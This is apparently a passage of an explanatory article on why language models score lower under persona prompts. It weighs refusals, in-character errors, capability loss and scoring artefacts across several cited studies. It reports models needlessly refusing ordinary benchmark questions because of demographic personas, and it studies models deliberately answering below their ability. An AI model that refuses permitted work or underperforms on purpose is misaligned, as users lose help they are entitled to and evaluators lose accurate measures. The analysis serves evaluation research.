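# Refusal, Role-Play or Lost Ability: What Lower Scores Mean When a Language Model Is Given a Persona

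## What could a lower score under a persona mean?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person or character, such as a nurse, a ten-year-old or a lifelong Republican. Researchers use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents and experimental subjects, and companies use them to set a chatbot's manner or to voice game characters. Models often score lower on tests with a persona prompt than without one, and it is harder to establish why the score drops than to show that it does.

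Suppose a model correctly answers "What is 17 × 24?" with 408, and is then asked the same question with instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. It may reply "Someone like me can't do sums like that" and give no answer. It may make a guess that fits the character, such as "Around 300, but numbers were never my strong point." Or it may work through the multiplication and make a slip, getting 340 for 17 × 20 but 58 instead of 68 for 17 × 4, and answer 398. A grading program records a zero for all three replies, even though they fail for different reasons.

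### How a reply becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Much of the work on personas uses MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on subjects from anatomy to law. To measure a persona's effect, researchers compare the model's accuracy under that persona with its accuracy on the same questions under a baseline, which is either no persona or a neutral one such as "a human".

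A program usually marks each reply by searching for a pattern such as "the answer is (B)" and checking the letter against the key. Researchers differ in how they score a reply that contains no letter. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) counts it as incorrect, while *ABCD* (2026) replaces it with a random option. Suppose a model under a persona declines 40 of 100 four-option questions and gets 48 of the remaining 60 right. Its score is 48 per cent if refusals count as wrong, about 58 if a random letter replaces each refusal, and 80 if refusals are left out. If the model scores 80 per cent without the persona, the drop is 32 points, about 22 points or zero, depending on the method.

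Answer extraction can also fail on replies that do contain an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same set of answers to maths problems and counted 1,159, 1,192 and 720 as correct. The lowest count came from a loose rule that sometimes took intermediate arithmetic as the final result. A persona that makes a model's replies chattier, or less likely to end with the answer in a standard form, could therefore lower its score without affecting its arithmetic.

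Many models write out their steps before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Readers can inspect the trace, as with the 58 in the multiplication, but personas also affect how it is written. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), models labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They wrote much simpler prose when given the persona of someone without formal education than when given a highly educated one. They also switched between describing the persona and speaking as that person. Plain or clumsy wording in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning got worse.

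As a model processes a passage, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer of the network and each position in the text. The hidden states at the last layer determine the scores for the possible next words. Researchers can record hidden states and look for patterns in them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects findings that traits such as sycophancy correspond to patterns in a model's internal activity, and that a prompt can strengthen or weaken these patterns. Researchers have reason to look because a right answer could, in principle, show up in the hidden states of a model that writes a wrong one.

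### The 2023 study

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) describe *Bias Runs Deep*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, as the first large-scale study of how personas affect reasoning. They tested four models with 19 personas in five groups (disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation) on 24 datasets containing nearly 4,000 questions. Of the datasets, 22 came from MMLU; the other two tested reasoning about sport and the writing of short Python programs. The models were GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-2-70b-chat and two releases of ChatGPT-3.5. All date from 2023 and are now several generations old.

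Most of the results are for the June 2023 release of ChatGPT-3.5. For each persona and dataset, the researchers averaged nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the persona instruction. As a neutral comparison, they used the persona "Human" with the same three wordings. The model scored about the same with this persona as with none, so the instructions by themselves did not measurably lower scores.

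The physically disabled and religious personas scored much lower, on average more than 35 per cent below "Human". These drops are relative, so a fall from 60 correct answers in 100 to 39 is a drop of 35 per cent. The largest drop for the religious persona was 69 per cent, in college chemistry, and the largest for the physically disabled persona was 64 per cent, in high-school world history. The able-bodied and physically disabled personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 datasets. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop.

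The figures for the other models rest on less evidence, because Gupta and colleagues tested them with only 12 personas, one instruction and a single run. All 12 personas scored significantly below "Human" on the November 2023 release of ChatGPT-3.5, and 10 of the 12 did on Llama-2. On GPT-4-Turbo, 5 of the 12 differed significantly, which is the source of the reported figure of bias in 42 per cent of personas. That figure counts the personas that differed but doesn't measure the size of the gaps, which were small. With nearly 4,000 questions, a difference of two or three points can be statistically significant. The figure also isn't comparable with the paper's 80 per cent for ChatGPT-3.5, which counts any persona whose score fell on at least one dataset.

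A later experiment found almost no effect. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave newer models one-line personas ("You are a migrant") and 1,800 MMLU questions, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Of 720 comparisons between personas, 5 were statistically significant, and 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests. Each comparison used only 100 questions, too few to detect a gap of a few points, but a drop as large as ChatGPT-3.5's would have been hard to miss. This isn't enough to conclude that newer models no longer have the problem, because the experiment also changed the wording and the answer format, and it didn't include disability or religion, where the 2023 drops were largest.

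### Four explanations

A refusal is a response that gives no answer, whatever reason the model states. Gupta and colleagues call this abstention, and found that it made up 58 per cent of errors for the physically disabled persona but under 11 per cent of errors for the political, racial and gender personas.

An in-character error is a wrong answer that a model gives because it suits the persona, when the model could give the right one under the same prompt. The guess of 300 is meant as an example, but that one line isn't enough to tell whether it is one.

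Capability loss means that a model given a persona prompt fails to work out an answer, such as 408, that it can work out without the prompt. The word "loss" is a little strong, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and the ability returns when the prompt is removed.

Another possibility, not covered by the pencil-and-paper example, is answer-channel failure. The evidence for the right answer is present, but the answer is wrong or missing because of the format, the position of the options or a bias towards one response. A model might work out 408 and then pick the letter next to 398. Marks and colleagues describe a case with no assigned persona. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, opened its visible reply by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No"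 on yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Sometimes only the marking is at fault. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows an extraction rule that took an answer from a model's reasoning but missed the final line, which stated the answer outright, because of its formatting.

### When a lower score is obedience

A model that answers below its own level under a persona may be following its instructions. In the 2023 study, one of the three instructions was "You are" and the persona, followed by "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." Another required answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the third described staying true to the role's "characteristics and attributes" as critical.

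The choice of instructions pushed in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues started with ten candidates and rejected any under which the model, playing an 18-year-old with a long list of attributes, got its own age, religion or hair colour wrong. This is a sensible check that the model has adopted the persona, but it also favours wordings that produce immersion. "You are" with nothing after it was one of the ten candidates but not one of the three they used. The wording also affected the results. Under one of the three instructions, the average drop for the physically disabled persona was 53 per cent, compared with 40 per cent across all three. They do not identify that instruction, so readers cannot check whether it was the sentence about knowledge and abilities.

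Gupta and colleagues reply that there is "no justifiable reason" for any of the 19 personas to score lower on any of the datasets. They are right about people, since nothing in "mirror the abilities of a physically disabled person" calls for a mistake in world history. Obedience could therefore produce the drop only if the model also had a false picture of the persona. That would be a different finding from damaged reasoning, because the model would be following the instruction competently but relying on a stereotype to do so.

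Some of their own results favour this reading. The plain physically disabled persona scored 71 per cent below the able-bodied one on world history. When the pair became a physically disabled historian and an able-bodied historian, the gap shrank to 2.5 per cent, so the model evidently still had what it needed to answer those questions as a disabled character. Another result fits less well. Describing the persona as "an expert in the subject", without naming a profession, left the gap at 76 per cent, but a model that simply played whatever level of competence the prompt specified should have responded to that too. Perhaps "historian" calls up a familiar kind of character and "expert in the subject" does not, but that is a guess.

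### What "deliberate" can mean

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to call an error in-character without implying that the model meant to fail. A language model continues text, so if the text so far describes a character, the likely continuation is whatever such a character would say. The paper distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that samples words from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters it produces. In this view, a character can appear to have beliefs and aims even though the simulator has none.

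They also argue that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that says it has thought of an object has not actually picked one. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A persona prompt presumably works similarly. The prompt "a religious person" doesn't specify how much chemistry the person knows, and the model fills that in anew on each run, so the same prompt might produce a refusal on one run and a correct answer on the next.

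Shanahan and colleagues sort false statements into three kinds without assuming human intentions. A model can make something up. It can say something false "in good faith" when it plays a truthful character but its weights hold wrong or outdated information. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup may still name France as champions. It can also say something false "deliberately" when it plays a deceptive character, such as a dishonest car dealer. Regenerating the reply helps to tell these apart, because invented answers vary widely while good-faith errors stay much the same. Deceptive answers may also be stable within one conversation, but they change from one listener to another, because the dealer lies to each buyer about whatever that buyer does not know.

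The guess of 300 for 17 × 24 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. The character is not deceiving anyone, since within the fiction 300 is an honest guess by someone bad at arithmetic. The mismatch is between the character, who can't work out 408, and the model simulating the character, whose weights can supply it. An in-character error therefore need only be deliberate in a weak sense that involves no wish to fail. The wrong answer depends on the role and would change if the role changed, and the model could still produce the right answer under the same prompt.

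Regenerating replies is less useful here than it is for lies, because answers will vary both when a character is guessing and when the model has lost track of the calculation. Four options also leave little room for answers to vary. The framework was proposed for base models, meaning models before the further training that makes them assistants, with the caveat that it was unclear how far the distinction between simulator and character survives that training. Three years later, Marks and colleagues argue that much of it does, and that the further training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, though they are also unsure how complete this account is.

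If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know the right temperature. A model's wrong answer under a persona may likewise be an in-character error, which resembles the intended mistake, or a sign of capability loss. Capability loss is odder than an author's ignorance, because the model answers the same question correctly without the persona.

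### Cases that strain the definitions

When ChatGPT-3.5 played a religious person, it declined to answer a physics question, saying its expertise was in faith and morality. The reply is a refusal because it contains no answer, and it is also clearly role-play. It can be both because "refusal" describes the reply and "in character" describes a cause. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for role-play across cultures, argues that a role-playing model should be limited to what its character knows, and that the model may know a fact its character should decline to give. Other refusals under a persona may have little to do with the role. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that needless refusals across demographic personas depended most on the model, then on the task, and only then on the persona, and that sensitive content triggered more of them. A practical approach is to record a refusal as a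 refusal and leave its cause open until there is other evidence.

Some replies both refuse and answer. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) asked models playing historical figures about events after the figures' deaths. The models sometimes said their knowledge was limited and then answered anyway, so the researchers coded "abstained" and "answered" as separate yes-or-no properties. They reasoned that in pure role-play, the character should decline questions about things it could not know, and accuracy on the questions it does answer should be the same as without the role. A drop in accuracy on answered questions would need another explanation.

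Carelessness is harder to classify. A model playing a bored teenager might write two hurried lines and make a mistake. The hurry suits the role, but nothing suggests that the model chose that particular wrong answer to suit it. Because the model never worked out the right answer, this counts as capability loss, even though the cause is a manner of writing and a request to slow down might fix it. The pattern of errors across many questions can help distinguish carelessness from errors that suit a role. Hurry should cause the most errors on long problems in any subject, whereas errors that suit a role should cluster in subjects where the role is supposed to be weak. In the 2023 results, the religious persona did much worse than the atheist one in natural science and computer science but matched it in mathematics. General carelessness would probably have lowered the mathematics score too, so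 the results point towards the stereotype, though they leave open whether it changed the answers or the quality of the work behind them.

A model may also answer "I'd say B" without trying to calculate anything, either in the text or, as far as anyone can tell, in its hidden states. On an old philosophical account of ability, someone can do a thing if they would succeed on trying, so a test without an attempt gives no evidence about ability. The case partly fits both definitions above. The model did not work out the answer, which looks like capability loss, but it might have done so under the same persona, which looks like in-character error. One way to decide is to keep the persona and change only the request, for instance by asking for full working. If the right answers return, the model had the ability but wasn't using it in the role. If they don't, capability loss is the better description.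 Strictly, though, a new request makes a new prompt, so deciding whether the model "could give the right one under the same prompt" always involves some judgement about which changes are small enough to allow.

### What depends on the answer

Refusals that cite a disability and errors that act one out both suggest a stereotype. Answer-channel failure may involve no stereotype, if the persona only changes the format of the replies. Capability loss would be worse for users than an open refusal, because nothing warns them that an answer is subtly wrong. An unchanged score doesn't show that a model is fair, either. In tests by Sorokovikova and colleagues, most of the models that showed almost no persona effect on MMLU still gave users different salary advice depending on their stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status, with 111 of 400 comparisons significant.

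A score under a persona shows that the model can do at least that well, but refusals and in-character errors may hide further ability. The score may reasonably be all that matters to someone who wants to use the model with that persona, but it is not enough to establish what the model is capable of.

When the goal is simulation, a lower score can be a success. A model playing a ten-year-old simulates the child poorly if it solves differential equations. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests for this fault by checking whether a character's speech and choices draw on things the character could not know. A general-knowledge benchmark cannot show whether a lower score reflects the character's real limits or a caricature. *Staying In Character* (2026) instead uses 4,386 multiple-choice questions drawn from eight novels, each with a fifth option, "I cannot answer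 this from my own knowledge." That option is the correct answer to 1,944 of the questions, and a model that picks the true fact on one of these is marked wrong.

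## How much of the drop comes from questions the model declines to answer?

Refusals are the easiest part of a lower score to count, since a reply with no answer usually looks different from a reply with one. If a benchmark marks refusals as wrong, the score is a product:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on the questions answered

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) call the two factors coverage and conditional accuracy. They had language models, without any persona, guess voters' race from their names and checked the guesses against what the voters had reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5 per cent of the voters but got 89.3 per cent of those right, so it correctly labelled 45.1 per cent of all the voters. It had the highest conditional accuracy of all the tools they compared but the lowest overall accuracy.

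A persona can lower the share of questions the model answers or its accuracy on the ones it does answer. We can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the drop each one caused, because that depends on which questions the model refused.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at baseline. Under a persona, it refuses 30 of the 100 questions and gets 42 of the remaining 70 right. The table splits the 70 correct baseline answers by whether the model refused the same question under the persona.

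| | 70 questions answered under the persona | 30 questions refused under the persona | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Right under the persona | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Difference | 12 | 16 | 28 |

So 16 of the 28 points come from refusals and 12 from wrong answers. More generally, let *c* be the share of questions answered under the persona and *a* the accuracy on them. Let *b*₁ be the baseline's accuracy on those same questions and *b*₂ its accuracy on the refused ones. Then

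drop = (1 − *c*) × *b*₂ + *c* × (*b*₁ − *a*)

which here is 0.3 × 0.533 + 0.7 × (0.771 − 0.6), or 0.16 + 0.12. The 12 points are a net figure: the model might have lost 20 answers that it had right at baseline and gained 8 that it had wrong.

A fair comparison that leaves out the refusals uses the baseline's score on the same 70 questions. The model got 42 of them right under the persona (60 per cent) and 54 at baseline (77 per cent), a gap of 17 points. Comparing the 60 per cent with the baseline's 70 per cent on all 100 questions gives a gap of only 10 points, because the refused questions were harder than average and leaving them out made the test easier under the persona. This second comparison can also overstate the gap. If 26 of the baseline's right answers had been among the refused questions, the gap on the rest would be only 3 points. The three headline numbers (70 right at baseline,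 30 refused, 42 right under the persona) are compatible with refusals lowering the score by anything from 0 to 30 points.

Real models do select easier questions. Pipal and colleagues also asked for the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters. Haiku labelled 8.2 per cent of them, and 85.1 per cent of its labels matched the name's majority gender. Genderize.io, a service that looks up name frequencies, labelled 79.3 per cent, and 70.4 per cent of its labels matched. On the 735 names that both labelled, each matched 85.4 per cent of the time, so Haiku's overall lead of nearly 15 points came entirely from the names it skipped.

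The worked example also doesn't show how well the model could do on the 30 refused questions under the persona. If it answered them all, its total score could be anywhere from 42, with all 30 wrong, to 72, with all 30 right. The total would be 60 if it matched its 60 per cent accuracy on the other questions, and about 50 if it picked at random among four options, but these are guesses. Narrowing the range requires getting answers to the refused questions, for instance with forced choice, where the model must pick one of the listed options.

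Refusals without a persona need counting too. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two arbitrary groups, a classic psychology experiment. In one condition, the model refused 23.8 per cent of the time with no persona, 2.5 per cent with an agreeable one and 1.9 per cent with a disagreeable one. That task has no right answers, but the same pattern on a knowledge test could make a persona seem to add ability when it had only reduced refusals.

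### The refusals in the 2023 study

Gupta and colleagues found that many of ChatGPT-3.5's replies declined to answer by citing a supposed limitation of the persona. As a physically disabled person, the model declined a question on the grounds that it could not read anything related to the sociologist Durkheim. As an atheist, it declined a question about absolute poverty because it did not believe that any higher power had drawn such a line. Refusals made up 58 per cent of errors for the physically disabled persona, 49 per cent for the religious persona, 35 per cent for the atheist persona, and under 11 per cent for the race, gender and politics personas.

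These are shares of the errors, not of the drop. In the worked example, refusals are 30 of the 58 errors (52 per cent) and account for 16 of the 28 points lost (57 per cent). The two shares are close in this example, but they need not be. If the baseline had also got all 30 refused questions wrong, refusals would still be 52 per cent of the errors but would explain none of the drop. Gupta and colleagues do not report how the baseline did on the refused questions, so the paper does not show that refusals caused 58 per cent of the physically disabled persona's drop.

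They did run a comparison that removes refusals without introducing the selection problem. For each of five pairs of personas, they compared accuracy only on the questions that the model answered under both. The gap narrowed for pairs in which refusals were common, such as able-bodied and physically disabled, but large differences remained. In college mathematics, for example, the Trump supporter persona scored 39 per cent lower than the Obama supporter persona in relative terms. Refusals can't explain these remaining differences, since the model answered every question in the comparison.

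The 39 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The set of refused questions changes from run to run, so the researchers used a single instruction and a single run for each persona. The college mathematics test has 99 questions. If the Obama supporter persona got 36 right, a 39 per cent drop means that the Trump supporter persona got 22, a difference of 14 questions. The figure is also one of 120 comparisons, from five pairs on 24 datasets. The main results average nine runs and include refusals. In those results, the fifth-largest gap for this pair is 16.9 per cent and college mathematics is not in the top five, so its averaged gap was evidently smaller than that or not statistically significant. The chosen instruction may have been unusually harsh, or the run may have been unlucky.

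Refusals are not a good reason to reject the broader finding. They made up under 11 per cent of the political personas' errors, and some of those personas' averaged gaps were large, at 48.6 per cent in writing short programs and 27.4 per cent on moral scenarios. Most of a gap that size has to come from wrong answers. The split between refusals and wrong answers is much less clear for the physically disabled persona.

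### How much depends on the model and the task

Refusal rates from one 2023 model are weak evidence about other models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* measured needless refusals with 15 personas and 16 open-weight models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive a text was, rated how polite it was, and did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average refusal rates were 14.68 per cent for offensiveness, 5.64 per cent for politeness and 1.37 per cent for inference.

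Two models account for most of the refusals. Llama-2-13B refused 87.36 per cent of the offensiveness prompts and Llama-2-7B refused 76.54 per cent, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Without the two Llama-2 models, the average refusal rate on offensiveness falls to about 5 per cent. On inference, the closest of the three tasks to an ordinary benchmark, the other 14 models refused about 0.03 per cent of the time.

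A model may refuse often for reasons that have little to do with the persona. Llama-2-13B refused about 75 per cent of the offensiveness prompts without a persona, and its refusal rate was 12.38 points higher with one. Qwen1.5-32B refused none without a persona and 17.27 per cent with one, so all of its refusals were due to the persona prompt. A study that reported only the rates under a persona would make Llama-2-13B look like the more serious case of persona bias.

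Both of the study's statistical methods ranked the persona below the model and the task, and the wording of the prompt last. That order describes averages, and some individual personas had large effects. In the regression, a Black persona multiplied the odds of refusal by about 14 relative to the reference persona, and a White persona by about 9. Switching the task from inference to politeness multiplied the odds by about 8. Wording also mattered more in some models than its last place suggests. Gemma-2-9B refused 39.65 per cent of offensiveness prompts that allowed an open reply, but 13.18 per cent across all formats. Open replies were a third of the prompts, so the model refused almost none in the stricter formats.

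The personas that triggered refusals also differed from those in the 2023 study. Black, White, transgender and Muslim personas drew the most refusals, while the Christian persona was among the five that drew the fewest. This seems more likely to come from safety training triggered by mentioning race next to an offensive text than from stereotypes about ability, which would hardly put both Black and White personas at the top. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found something similar when the identity belonged to the user. Statements such as "I'm Black Male" raised refusals, while phrasing the request in a dialect associated with the same group reduced them to almost nothing. Refusals triggered by sensitive words have little in common with ChatGPT-3.5's responses to chemistry questions, in which it role-played being unable to answer.

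Newer results still vary with the model and the topic. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which had small open models rate texts under personas, the highest refusal rate was 4.01 per cent, and counting refusals as wrong answers did not change the ranking of the models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put biographies into prompts about political topics such as Gaza and abortion. On the first attempt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7 per cent of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 per cent and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 per cent. Reasoning models without a persona rarely refuse ordinary test questions. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) report that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did not decline any answerable questions in mathematics, history or science. If such a model started refusing algebra questions under a persona, the persona would be the most likely cause.

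### What counts as a refusal

All of these rates depend on a program that identifies refusals. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "it's impossible". The list also includes "no" followed by a comma. Some of the prompts asked whether a person of a given kind "would" classify a pair of sentences in a certain way, so an answer like "No, they would call it neutral" could be miscounted as a refusal.

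A more important gap for personas is that the list misses refusals made in character. Many of the refusals that Gupta and colleagues quote begin with "As a physically-disabled person" or "As a religious person", which none of the listed openings match. The researchers did not check their detector against human judgement, and expected any missed refusals to be spread evenly enough not to change the results. But in-character refusals would probably cluster in the personas whose stereotype includes some incapacity, so the refusal rate measured for the physically disabled persona could be too low. It is hard to guess how often this happened, because the prompts asked how such a person would label a text, which may have invited less role-play than telling the model "You are" such a person.

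The way refusals are detected can change the result. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what should be done for American and North Korean people with various mental-health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. Their first search pattern looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of the model's refusals used a curly one. That pattern found 1.15 times as many refusals for North Korean prompts as for American ones. When the pattern included both apostrophes, the ratio was 1.76. Bose ran into the same problem, and until it was fixed, the refusals in the points task looked like badly formatted answers.

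Searching the whole reply for such phrases finds more refusals but also flags some answers, for example "I cannot rule out (B), but (C) fits better." In another set of replies, Kashif and colleagues flagged 67 this way and confirmed by hand that 63 were refusals.

The alternative is to have a second language model judge each reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions that mostly should not get a direct answer, because they lack a key fact, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Human annotators labelled 300 replies as full, partial or no abstention, and the researchers used half to develop the judge and half to test it. The judge they chose, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the human labels 88 per cent of the time. It caught 83 per cent of the abstentions, and 86 per cent of the replies it flagged were abstentions. GPT-4o caught only 77 per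 cent of the abstentions, but 96 per cent of the replies it flagged were abstentions.

If the Llama judge did equally well on the worked example, it would find about 25 of the 30 refusals and wrongly flag about 4 answers. Its total of about 29 would be close to the true count, but around nine questions would be in the wrong column of the table, which would change the split between refusals and errors.

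A more basic problem is that Kirichenko and colleagues' judge uses a broad definition of abstention, which includes replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. This suits a benchmark about admitting ignorance, but a model with a persona might reply, "I'm only a farmer, so I can't be sure, but I'd say (B)". The judge might call this an abstention, while the grading program would mark it as correct. The reply would then count as both a refusal and a correct answer, and the multiplication at the start of this section would no longer work. The judge also receives a label for whether the question should be declined. On an ordinary benchmark that label would always be "no", which could make the judge more likely to miss refusals.

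Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for replies that give a disclaimer and then answer. After they had removed the refusals, 28 of the 160 remaining replies about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Outright refusals, by contrast, mostly concerned North Koreans, so merging the two categories would have made the groups look more alike than they were. For a persona study with an answer key, the natural rule is to count a reply as answered if it commits to an option and to record any disclaimer separately.

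### Telling the model to answer

If refusals explained most of the drop, we might expect most of it to disappear when the model is told not to refuse. Gupta and colleagues tested this instruction and several other additions to the persona prompt on ChatGPT-3.5, using two pairs of personas with four MMLU subjects each. The table gives the average relative drop across the four subjects for some of these instructions.

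| Addition to the prompt | Physically disabled, compared with able-bodied | Religious, compared with atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| "Don't refuse to answer the question" | 48% | 51% |
| A sterner version: refusing "is not acceptable" | 26% | 46% |
| Make every effort "while staying within the scope of this role" | 39% | 83% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
| Treat the role's competence as equal to any human's | 25% | 59% |
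| Persona is "an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
| Persona has a named profession, such as lawyer or physicist | 6% | 1% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that general instructions have little or no effect, which is fair for the short "don't refuse" and mostly fair for the religious persona. It seems too pessimistic for the physically disabled persona, where the sterner wording reduced the drop in all four subjects, for instance from 37.5 to 12.8 per cent in mathematics. Some of these changes must be noise, because several of the subjects have only about 100 questions and the same instruction sometimes reduced the drop in one subject and increased it in another.

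The most informative failure is the instruction to make every effort within the role, which raised the religious persona's drop from 53 to 83 per cent instead of reducing it. The second half of the instruction probably caused this by reminding the model to stay in a role that it already portrays as ignorant of science. The increase fits role-play better than damaged reasoning, though a prompt that made the model reason worse could produce the same number.

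Naming a profession reduced the drop far more than anything else, for other personas as well as the disabled historian. But Gupta and colleagues object that someone writing a prompt for an open-ended conversation can't know in advance which profession to name. The vaguer "expert in the subject" cut the religious persona's drop by more than half but failed for the physically disabled persona, so the same wording apparently doesn't work against both stereotypes.

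Telling a model not to refuse might leave much of the gap in place even if the model always obeyed. Pipal and colleagues tried four versions of their instruction, and every version that lowered refusals also lowered accuracy on the names that Haiku and the other models labelled. This would be expected if the models had been skipping the hard names. In the worked example, a model that stopped refusing and got only 5 of the 30 questions right would rise from 42 to 47, still 23 points below the baseline. Gupta and colleagues report the gap between personas for each remedy but not the refusal rate, so an unchanged gap could mean that ChatGPT-3.5 kept refusing or that it answered wrongly.

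## How well can a model answer below its own ability on purpose?

In-character error can explain a lower score only if models can answer below their own level on purpose. If they do this badly even when asked to, in-character error is unlikely to explain a large drop under a persona that never mentions ability. The most useful evidence comes from education and clinical training, where developers want simulated pupils who make mistakes and simulated patients who have symptoms, and where researchers often have real people's answers to compare with the model's.

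### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a "competence paradox" in which a model trained to be broadly capable has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. To play a child who gets 82 − 25 wrong because they never learned to borrow in subtraction, the model has to hold back a method it has learned. Yuan and colleagues argue that it can't really "unknow" the method, so expert habits keep shaping its answers.

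Yuan and colleagues propose giving the simulator an epistemic boundary, an explicit specification of the concepts, strategies and resources the simulated learner can use at a given moment, and of the gaps or misconceptions behind its errors. For the subtraction example, the boundary might specify that the child works column by column and always takes the smaller digit from the larger. A child who does this would answer 63 for 82 − 25 but would correctly answer 62 for 87 − 25. They grade simulators from E0, with no stated limits, to E4, where the limits are fitted to records of real learners. A prompt like "You are a religious person" belongs at E0. So does the 2023 instruction to mirror a persona's "knowledge and abilities", because it doesn't specify what they are.

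A model playing a pupil can match real pupils in its average score, in which questions it misses, or in the misconceptions behind its wrong answers. Matching the average is the weakest evidence that the model chose its errors, because changing right answers to wrong ones at random can produce any lower average. Missing the same questions as real pupils rules out purely random errors, but it doesn't show that the model chose them, because a model whose reasoning had got worse would also miss mostly hard questions.

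A consistent misconception is much better evidence of selection. Neither random slips nor generally worse reasoning would keep producing 63 for one sum and 62 for the other. On four-option questions where one wrong option fits the misconception, random wrong answers would pick it a third of the time, so ten in a row would happen about once in 59,000 attempts.

### Simulated fifth-graders

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had answered reading-comprehension questions on 156 texts. The prompt asked the model to answer "as a typical 10-11 year old student would" and added that the student might not always be right. The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7 per cent of their answers right, while the models got between 95.6 per cent (Mixtral-8x22B) and 98.5 per cent (Gemini-3.7-Flash). Even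 if the models would have scored 100 per cent without the persona, it lowered their scores by at most 4.4 points. However, the prompt allowed only the bare answer, which may have made it harder for them to act the part.

Balog and Bakken also directly asked two of the models to score lower. The prompt described a below-average reader who gets 65–70 per cent of questions right and makes "realistic mistakes on the harder questions". Llama-3.3-70B mostly didn't comply and stayed about 28 points above the pupils, while Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within about 7 points of them. The two models had scored almost the same under the plain persona, so those scores didn't predict which would comply.

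To test whether matching the pupils' average score is enough, they randomly changed right answers given under the plain persona to wrong ones until the averages matched. For Llama, this changed about 29 per cent of the right answers. The table gives the results for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, with pupils and guessing for comparison. The last column shows how closely the order of question difficulty for each test-taker matches the order for the pupils, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

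| Test-taker | Average score | Rank correlation with pupils' difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 66.1% | 0.845 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.319 |
| Gemini as a fifth-grader | 97.2% | 0.220 |
| Gemini asked for 65–70 per cent | within 7.3 points of the pupils | 0.320 |
| Gemini as a fifth-grader, right answers flipped at random | same as the pupils | 0.090 |
| Gemini answering from four noted facts | within 3.1 points of the pupils | 0.295 |

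Random flipping matched the average almost exactly but lost most of the information about which questions are hard. For Llama, the rank correlation fell to 0.065. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was still 0.22 for Llama and 0.27 for Gemini, probably because the models' few original wrong answers stayed wrong after the flipping.

Gemini lowered its score when told to, but its errors tracked the pupils' difficulties no better than random guessing did. The correlation was 0.320, higher than for random flips but almost the same as the 0.319 for guessing. The question format alone can produce a correlation of this size, because a guesser is right half the time on true-or-false questions and much less often on questions that require ticking every correct box, which were also the hardest for the pupils.

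Gemini's errors may have been in character rather than random, even though they matched real people poorly. They may have reflected a consistent but false stereotype of what ten-year-olds find hard, in which case Gemini would tend to miss the same questions each time.

Taking information away lowered the scores much more reliably than asking the model to answer below its ability. In one version, the model read the text, noted at most four facts, and then answered from those notes without the text. All six models came within 13 points of the pupils' average. Keeping four facts at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important, so the limit itself seems to explain most of the drop. The model often no longer had the information it needed to answer, so these errors aren't in-character errors.

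### Right average, wrong mistakes

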